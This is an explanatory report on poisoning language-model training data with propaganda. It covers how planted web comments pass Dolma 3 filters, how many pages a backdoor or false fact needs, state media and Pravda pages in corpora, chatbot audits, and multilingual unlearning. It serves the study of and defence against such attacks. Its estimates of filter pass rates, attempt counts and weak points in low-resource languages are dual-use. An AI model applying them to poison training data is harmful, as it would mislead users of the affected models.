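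Further training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals either. In one Qwen experiment, 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of answers beginning with the planted city from 121 to 146 out of 165. After training on the true capitals, models preferred them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, the same models found the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after identical training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, rather than replacing them, the corrected models scored 82.7%.

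## Can false text planted on the web reach the training data?

In the experiments on repetition, researchers put false text directly into the training data, but a propagandist can only publish it online and hope that developers collect it. Each of the several steps between a web page and a training corpus discards some text.

A program called a crawler first downloads the page. Many developers start from the copies that Common Crawl publishes. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl deliberately removes very little, and its crawler favours domains that other sites often link to. Software then extracts the readable text from the page's code, identifies its language, and deletes near-copies and pages that look like spam or gibberish. Some developers also score pages for quality, and some have a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose.

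Earlier research concentrated on a few well-known sources. Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that attackers could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web addresses that published datasets still listed. A corpus contains Wikipedia as it stood when someone copied it, so a false edit can enter the corpus even if editors remove it from Wikipedia a day later. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for the OLMo models. The earlier work also did not follow planted text through the filters applied to training data.

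### How many planted comments would get through?

Graf and colleagues estimated the risk from reader comments, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. They searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for comments. They then replaced comments in their own copies of the pages with planted text averaging 37.5 words and ran the copies through the filters for Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
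|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let 5.5% of the pages through. The end result is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The planted text did not make a page much more likely to fail, since 7.2% of the pages passed the filters with their original comments. The filters apply to whole pages, so a comment mostly passes or fails with the article above it.

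Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure assumes that someone plants a comment on every page that has comments. In another of their counts, only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Including only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and spam protection would lower it further. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. The filters discard most crawled pages, so planted comments would make up a larger share of what remains.

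If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 planted pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Souly and colleagues found that 250 was enough for a backdoor in their experiments, and Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage that many attempts. A false fact would probably need far more pages. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which would take 1.5 to 7.5 million attempts at the same rate. Their documents were also about ten times as long as the comments.

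Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined on Common Crawl pages. Browsers load most advertisements by running scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

Rewriting by a language model offers little protection against false claims. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 300 pages in the style of Wikipedia, the planted claim survived in 65.3% of them. Backdoor trigger phrases survived in only 6.7% of pages, and random characters in 1.2%. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it can leave a fluent false claim intact and make it look more like an encyclopedia entry.

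### Would the comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on English web text mixed with planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They compared the probabilities the models gave to each new sentence and to the same sentence with the two names swapped. Models trained without the planted text favoured the promoted company 52% to 55% of the time. This rose to between 71% and 74% when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

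Instruction tuning removed more of the preference in larger models. In the smallest model, the score increase from the planted text fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 after tuning. In the largest, it fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies.

Model size alone is probably not a reliable defence, because the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived instruction tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Variety in the planted texts may be one reason for the difference. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, and at the highest dose each text must have appeared more than a thousand times. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a lack of variety also limited what a model did with a claim.

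Before tuning, the lowest dose of planted text, 0.001% of tokens, shifted the smallest model by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. The largest model also trained on more text, so the same share gave it about 520,000 planted tokens, compared with about 26,000 for the smallest. The bigger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to influence.

The tests measured preferences between companies, and a false fact with a definite answer might be harder to plant. All the tests were in English, so they don't show whether the effect transfers to other languages.

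### Are filters weaker in other languages?

The English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, many of which a developer building a multilingual model would want to keep. Without the filter, the estimate for comments would rise from 0.13% to 0.33% if the other filters let the same shares through. This is only an illustration, since a quality filter designed for English may treat other languages quite differently.

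What developers have published about their filters supports only part of the common assumption that falsehoods get through filters more easily in languages other than English. The assumption is plausible, and Lu and Koehn built their news experiment around it.

The most detailed account is *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open corpus of non-English web pages drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. The filters check for signs of bad text, such as repeated lines, odd word lengths or too few of a language's most common words. Penedo and colleagues adjusted the limits for each language, because a normal word length in German would be abnormal in Chinese.

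Neither these rules nor the English filters check whether a text is true. In one test by Graf and colleagues, the quality filter accepted an English page containing a planted comment that claimed gravity does not exist in Australia. A well-written false news story should pass the filters easily in either language.

English gets some extra screening. Dolma 3 has a quality classifier on top of its rules, whereas FineWeb2 relies solely on rules, according to *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which proposes a classifier for many languages. Developers who use FineWeb2 may add little filtering of their own. The developers of *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, added only an obscenity filter and a step to remove test questions. The extra English screening might catch more crude propaganda sites. But Penedo and colleagues did not measure how many falsehoods pass their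 filters, and Graf and colleagues tested only a pipeline that keeps English, so the common assumption remains unproven.

Removing near-copies should weaken campaigns that publish the same article many times. However, Penedo and colleagues searched for copies within each language separately, so ten translations of a story would count as ten documents. They also restored some repetition afterwards. Pages whose number of copies was typical of good text appear up to ten times in the final mixture, while pages with very many copies usually appear once.

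For small languages, identifying the language is a more basic problem. At one stage, Penedo and colleagues had two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a West African language with about a million speakers, but most of it was English and German. Their list of common Dagbani words contained many English ones, because small Wikipedias often hold English pages awaiting translation. Filtering with a corrected list removed more than 99% of the text. In a sample labelled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, native speakers found that only 2.1% of the pages were in Gilaki, and an extra filter raised this to 27.2%. A false story in English or Persian could therefore enter a corpus under the label of a smaller language, and someone counting pages by label would be wrong about which language the model learned it in.

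Fewer false pages are also needed to make up a given share of a small corpus. FineWeb2 has about 699 million documents in Russian and 1.8 million in Armenian, so a thousand false pages would be about one in 700,000 Russian documents and one in 1,800 Armenian ones. Graf and colleagues suggest that this makes attacks on lower-resource languages especially worrying, though they did not test it. The share probably matters less for an invented event that no other document contradicts.

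In 1,320 of the 1,868 corpora, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In those languages, false edits to Wikipedia could matter much more than in English. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes 1,907 links from Wikipedia pages in 44 languages to the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin articles in bulk. A link doesn't show that the Wikipedia page repeats a false claim, but it may make Common Crawl more likely to visit the site.

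### Chinese state media in training data

The best evidence that propaganda has already reached training data comes from a study of state media, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from web crawls, with about 730,000 known articles. Most of the articles were newspaper stories that followed a script from the central government, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. According to the project's website, a document counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of these collections.

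The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

The makers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized phrases typical of state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX, so their training data probably contained state media text.

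To test its effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese documents and then gave it ordinary English instruction tuning. When asked about China in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the one trained on the same amount of ordinary web text answered that it is an autocratic state.

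The change also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean. Of these three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and Korean the fewest. Facts also transfer better between languages with a common script. However, the study measured how favourable the answers were, and an answer can become more favourable without containing a false fact.

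Commercial models behave as one would expect if such text had influenced them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. When a language model was the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's.

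Waight and colleagues also looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. These comparisons alone can't identify the cause. Chinese web text might be more favourable to the government even without state scripts, since its authors differ from those writing in English and censors remove criticism. The training experiment supports a specific role for the scripted articles, but it used an open model that had seen little Chinese. The commercial models are several generations old, though Waight and colleagues report replicating the memory test and both comparisons with newer ones.

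Even so, the combined evidence that state media affects models through their training data is strong. It is less clear how much of this evidence applies to a disinformation campaign, because a new network of websites starts without the presence that state media has built up. The Chinese government has shaped newspapers for decades, and other sites have copied their wording into millions of documents.

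### Counting Pravda pages

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to plant false text in training data. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) believe its operators almost certainly want to influence language models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

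DFRLab tested whether a model had memorised such pages by giving the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. But this model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. The claim that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is therefore a forecast that has not been tested directly.

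The same method worked on an older article, a January 2023 story in which the Russian state broadcaster RT promoted the false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the story at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

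DFRLab takes the failed test as a sign that text in Common Crawl does not always reach a model. That is true, because developers filter the data, but the test is weak evidence for it. Models reproduce only a small part of their training data, so the Doppelgänger pages might have been in it even though the model did not reproduce them.

Whether planted text reaches the training data also depends partly on chance. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media. Many of its websites load their articles through scripts, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. The firms' press releases did not depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War almost word for word.

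Brandizzi's blog post *The Digital Poisoners* gives a much larger count. It covers 306 domains linked to the network and reports nearly two million non-English documents from them in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. The count probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. It begins with thousands of documents in 2013, long before the network's English site began to grow, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages with established newspapers called Pravda. Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% of the documents were clear propaganda.

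### One claim, many languages

A chatbot that repeats the story about biological laboratories in English, Spanish and Hindi may have learned it in Russian and carried it over to the other languages, or it may have been trained on the story in all of them.

False claims often circulate in several languages. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in translation*, collected 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages and used software to link those about similar claims. Fact-checkers had examined 10.26% of the claims more than once, and 32.26% of these repeated claims had crossed between languages. That is about 3% of all the claims, but it probably understates the spread. An earlier version of the study notes that fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have gone viral, and that nearly half of the organisations in their main international network work in English.

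A model could therefore give the same false answer in many languages without any transfer between languages inside the model. Knowing which languages share the answer doesn't show whether such transfer happened, either. Quelle and colleagues found that claims spread mostly within a language or a language family, and Wang and colleagues found that invented facts also transferred more easily among related languages inside a model. If a model repeats a rumour in Spanish and Portuguese but not in Japanese, the rumour could have been in the training data in both languages, or it could have transferred from one to the other inside the model.

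Experiments with controlled training text matter so much, even though their models are small, because Lu and Koehn, and Oji and colleagues, knew which languages their models could have learned a claim from. When a commercial model repeats a real rumour, outsiders can't check its training data.

With an open corpus, researchers could search for a claim in every language before testing a model for it. They would need to search by meaning, because claims change as they spread, and Quelle and colleagues found that they change more when they cross into another language. A search for the original wording could miss the Spanish version of a Russian rumour, and researchers could then conclude that the model had transferred the falsehood from Russian when it had learned it separately from Spanish text.

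## When a chatbot repeats propaganda, is its training data to blame?

Most research on propaganda in commercial chatbots consists of audits. Researchers ask several chatbots about known false claims and count how often the answers repeat a claim or cite a suspect website. Many of these chatbots search the web before they answer, so high counts don't prove that propagandists reached the models through their training data, though some commentators have treated them as proof.

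### The Pravda network

Much of the concern is about the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. According to DFRLab, it consists of hundreds of news aggregators that have targeted more than eighty countries and regions and rely heavily on machine translation. The sites almost exclusively republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin bloggers and Russian officials. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

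Few people seem to read the network's sites. According to the German broadcaster DW, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the audience of some of them at about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14.4 million for RT's website. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, warned that the network's articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, a tactic it called LLM grooming.

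There is some direct evidence that propagandists intend to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks to shape people's understanding of politics and chatbots' answers about it. These plans don't show that the method works, though, and propagandists have a reason to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

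LLM grooming can mean getting text into the training data, so that models learn from it, or into search results, so that chatbots cite it. A developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches, but DFRLab argues that only expensive retraining can repair a model that has learned from harmful text.

### NewsGuard's 33%

The most widely cited figure comes from NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, using three wordings per claim, for a total of 450 responses. *Don't ask ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of responses, gave no answer in 18.22% and debunked the claim in 48.22%.

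Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots and flooding search results and web crawlers. Others turned this into a claim about training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, cites the audit and describes the network's articles as part of the training data of major chatbots. A count of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims can't establish that its articles were in their training data.

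The 33% is also hard to interpret as a measure of what users encounter. Critics say NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. According to a polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to be counted.

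In NewsGuard's follow-up published that June, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. The comparable figure for March is about 52%, since both figures count non-answers as well as repeated claims. If the tests were alike, the chatbots improved very quickly. Blocking some websites from search could lower the figure much sooner than retraining ten companies' models, but easier questions could also lower it.

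### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues offered a different explanation for such answers in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They pointed to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable text that unreliable sources dominate the search results. If only Pravda sites have written about an invented laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot that searches for it will find those sites, whether or not anyone set out to manipulate chatbots.

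On 22 April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok through their ordinary web interfaces. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning about the claim. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and they were concentrated in answers to the narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, so data voids are the better explanation.

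Their low rates are good evidence that chatbots did not routinely repeat such claims in English. The argument about causes is weaker, because planted text should work best where little else contradicts it, whether a model was trained on it or found it in a search. Citations are also weak evidence of what a model learned in training, since it can repeat that material without citing anything.

Alyukov and colleagues counted 21 answers that supported a false claim, and only four of them used Pravda links as support. About 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which hardly ever cited the network. The 17 answers without Pravda links could have come from other websites, training data or guesses. The researchers think guesses are unlikely, because several chatbots supported the same claims, but they do not rule them out.

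Most replies to the data-void explanation argue that it is compatible with grooming. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the findings of Alyukov and colleagues do not contradict NewsGuard's. Before the Harvard journal published their study, Sadeghi (2025) had already described data voids, in *AI and Data Voids*, as a route by which propaganda reaches chatbots. The think tank ISD also treats data voids as the target of grooming. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void on purpose.

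The replies are persuasive on this point, because a propagandist who invents an event also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered.

### Sources cited during Latvia's election

The largest audit so far measured which websites chatbots cite. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, studied Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. The researchers put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews in Latvian, Russian and English. They collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks before and after the vote.

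| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The gap between Russian and Latvian appeared in 52 of the 54 questions, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), a summary by the Estonian volunteer group Propastop. When the question was whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, as many as 80% of answers cited such sources.

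An answer can cite a hostile source and still be accurate. Answers to factual questions were mostly accurate, and some of the citations were merely odd, such as when Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission to explain how Latvians vote. But only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most common hostile state media identified them as such.

The Pravda network, which had caused most of the alarm, accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions were cited far more often. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives.

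Citations of hostile sources did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that differences in how often the assistants cited these sources came mainly from how they retrieve pages rather than from coordinated interference. A steady rate is evidence against a campaign timed for the election, but it is equally consistent with a long-running one. The differences between assistants are stronger evidence that retrieval matters. In Russian, 57.5% of Gemini's answers cited a hostile source, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's service, although both could search the same web. Claude also almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti shortly before the election, which looks like a change to its search system or filters.

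An earlier ISD audit, from October 2025, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. According to Odessa Journal, OpenAI replied that part of the problem came from search results, not from manipulation of the model. Riddle reported that the language of the question mattered little, but the audit did not include questions in Russian.

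Company rules can also make a chatbot's answers depend on the language of the question. When the Policy Genome project tested six chatbots, Yandex's Russian chatbot Alice refused to answer questions in English, according to Euronews (2026). Different answers in different languages are therefore not enough to show that the training data differs.

### Audits that chose the hardest questions

The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses online disinformation risks, tested chatbots only on data voids. For its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

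Those totals include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers, still far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference, so GDI's rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

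One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry made this claim in July 2026, and GDI describes it as false. Mistral answered the question eight times and gave four kinds of answer, from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence supported the claim. Claude reported the ministry's claim and said it had found no independent confirmation.

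In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five language models on claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, set it up in 2021. For *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine questioned the models in English, German and French about 50 of the foundation's stories, including one claiming that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products.

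Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of about 3,000 answers served the foundation's aims by endorsing a claim or treating it as part of a legitimate debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claim. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that they had tested a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product.

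Miller and colleagues attribute the results to manipulated retrieval. In *AI Manipulation* (2026), Miller points to 437 different links in the answers and to the foundation's web pages, 98% of which let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The flyingpenguin post objects that a standard WordPress plugin produces this setting, which also appears on Demos's own site. It also argues that the test can't distinguish retrieval from memory. Links suggest retrieval but don't prove it, because a model can also recall web addresses from memory. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B a company's name, the model recalled the company's web address and phone number without any search.

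The Armenian news outlet CivilNet published a smaller audit, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026). In March 2026, fake videos showed the rock singers Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked four chatbots, twice each in Armenian, Russian and English, whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

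The fake videos probably did not cause these answers. Claude's main example in Russian was Serj Tankian of System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet found no such criticism by any of them. A model that had learned from the videos, or found them in a search, would more likely have named Mustaine or Filth. The question is easy to answer with a guess, because prominent artists often criticise politicians. On the six other false stories in the audit, neutral questions produced only one wrong answer.

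### Search results or parameters?

The date of a claim sometimes shows whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it through search. On 20 October 2026 a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Training and releasing a new model normally takes much longer than two weeks, so the tools almost certainly found the story through search. The same reasoning applies to Volnoye, since Mistral described the village's capture as of August, weeks after Russia announced it.

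GDI found that a missing citation is not reliable evidence that an older claim came from training data, because Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations.

GDI also blocked 191 websites from Claude's searches. These sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and in only one of the matching 34 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Other websites may have carried the same claims, or the wording of the questions may have encouraged agreement. Claude is unlikely to have learned claims as recent as the one about Volnoye in training.

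One audit did test models with search switched off, so they had to answer from their parameters alone, according to AI Directory. Estonian researchers working with Propastop asked the models in English, Estonian and Russian about 14 themes of Russian propaganda, including Crimea and the Second World War in the Baltic states. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on what appears to be the same study, says that propaganda-style prompts could still steer many of the models.

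This shows that search is not the only source of such answers, but it doesn't identify a planted claim. People have written about Crimea and the war for years in all three languages, and a model can agree with a loaded question even if it never learned the claim. The best evidence of propaganda in a model's parameters is still the training data research described earlier, in which Llama completed an old RT article and Chinese state media shifted a model's answers.

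### How to separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more by asking the same questions under different conditions. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a specific false claim, such as that a minister owns a villa in Spain.

| Condition | The chatbot found it by search | The model learned it in training | The model guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on, days after publication | Can appear | Should not appear | Can appear |
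| Search off, model trained before publication | Should not appear | Should not appear | Can appear |
| Search off, model trained after publication | Should not appear | Can appear | Can appear, about as often as before |

The comparison between the two models with search off is the most informative. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the older model mentions the villa in 2% of answers and the newer one in 20%. Guessing explains the 2%, and the increase suggests that the newer model learned the claim. But the newer model might simply be more inclined to agree with questions. Researchers can check this by asking both models about similar claims that nobody has published. If agreement with those claims rises just as much, training on the villa story did not cause the increase.

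The chatbot can also be tested in another language. If the villa story has appeared only in Russian and the newer model repeats it in Latvian with search off, the claim has probably crossed between languages inside the model, as in the laboratory experiments. The same answer with search on would be much weaker evidence, because the chatbot could have found a Russian page and translated it.

Finding such a claim is difficult, since the Pravda network translates its articles by machine and copies spread quickly. Researchers could plant a harmless invented claim, but they might wait a year or more for a new model, and the developer's filters might discard the page containing it. They would also need access to the same model with and without search, because a consumer chatbot and the developer version may differ in other ways. None of the audits above made this full set of comparisons.

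### What this means for smaller languages

GlobalLies, a benchmark presented at the ACL conference in 2026, is about a different risk. It measures how often models write falsehoods when users ask for them, and finds higher rates in many low-resource languages.

In CivilNet's full audit of 504 answers, instructions to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, produced propaganda in 53.3% of answers, compared with 7.2% for neutral questions and 4.2% for questions with a false premise. An average of these rates would reveal little about what an ordinary user sees, though the high figure matters to anyone worried about how easily chatbots can produce propaganda in Armenian.

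People who simply ask a chatbot questions are not necessarily worse off using a small language. In the Latvian audit, answers in Latvian cited the fewest hostile sources, and answers in Russian, which has far more text online, cited the most. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the same pattern in 13,476 answers about Sweden's 2026 election. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian answers, 0.1% of Swedish ones and under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. The difference seems to depend on who publishes about a subject in each language, and Russia has spent decades publishing for Russian speakers abroad.

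This is somewhat reassuring about election coverage, but it may not apply to subjects that local media neglect. In a language with few publishers, a handful of machine-translated pages could fill a data void. Laboratory results also suggest that false text displaces known facts more easily in low-resource languages, so the same pages could do more damage if they reached the training data.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend that public authorities make reliable information available in several languages. New pages can improve search results within days and may later improve the training data, but they would not remove a falsehood that a model has already learned.

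## Can a fabricated fact be removed from every language at once?

Suppose a developer discovers that a finished model repeats the false story about hidden messages in a museum's artworks. Training a new model without the false articles would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a single claim from an existing model. The main method is unlearning, which is further training that makes the model less likely to produce particular text. In a multilingual model, unlearning has to work even in languages the developer never checks.

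### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers the loss on every text. The unlearning procedure that Lu and Koehn used lowers it on some texts and raises it on others, by minimising

(average loss on the text to keep) − (average loss on the text to forget)

The training program adjusts the parameters by gradient descent on the text to keep, as usual, and by gradient ascent on the text to forget. Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes the false articles less probable.

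The loss on the text to keep can't fall below zero, but the loss on the text to forget has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the text becomes less probable. Training can therefore keep improving the formula's score long after the model has stopped repeating the false claim, even if this ruins the model's command of the language. Lu and Koehn stopped training if the model's grades on the real stories dropped by more than 20%, or if perplexity reached 150.

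GPT-4 wrote new real and false test articles about each of the 100 stories (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number per story). The new false articles had a similarity score of only 0.28 with those used in training, compared with 0.86 among the original false articles, so a model could not pass the test just by forgetting particular sentences.

### Four attempts on the false news stories

When the model had learned the fabrications in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. False answers were much harder to remove from the other eight models, which had learned the fabrications in a different language. The table shows how the number of false answers changed in these eight models, by the language used for unlearning.

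| Text to forget | Asked in the source language | Asked in English | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | −55% | −90% | −63% | Smaller drop, with some increases |
| In the source language | −97% | +11% | Little change | −84% |
| In 20 other languages | Not given | +30% | +25% | +117% |
| Half in English, half in the source language | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

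Unlearning in English reached the 55% reduction early, and more training brought no improvement. A developer who checked only English answers would see a 90% drop and might consider the problem solved, even though the model still gave almost half as many false answers as before in the story's original language.

The 20 other languages ranged from Spanish and Japanese to Tigrinya and Lingala and included none of the experiment's original nine. Lu and Koehn tested three of the 20 and found that false answers fell in those three but rose in the original languages.

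These are relative changes, so the smaller ones may mean little. If a model had repeated 30 of the 100 claims in English, an 11% increase would be about three more answers, which could easily be chance. A 117% increase would take a count from 20 to 43.

Unlearning in a close relative of the source language was unreliable. Unlearning with Dutch text removed 27 false answers to German questions from the model that had learned its fabrications in German, but unlearning with Hindi text removed only three false answers to Urdu questions from the model that had learned them in Urdu.

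Lu and Koehn conclude in their abstract that "only" the combination of English and the source language removes the false claims from every language. That combination worked in their experiment, but they did not try pairing the source language with, for example, French, so the experiment doesn't show that English is essential.

### Forgetting or damage?

Unlearning could stop a model from repeating a false story in Hausa by damaging its ability to write Hausa. To check for such damage, Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the chat version of Llama 3 and tested the resulting models on translated school mathematics and science questions. The table shows the share of correct answers before unlearning and the change in percentage points afterwards.

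| Language of the test | Correct before unlearning | Change after unlearning in English | Change after unlearning in the source language | Change after unlearning in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | −7 | −25 | 0 |
| German | 79% | 0 | −24 | 0 |
| Russian | 78% | −10 | −26 | 0 |
| French | 77% | +1 | −26 | +1 |
| Chinese | 77% | −10 | −47 | −2 |
| Urdu | 64% | −21 | −38 | −1 |
| Hausa | 30% | −3 | −23 | 0 |

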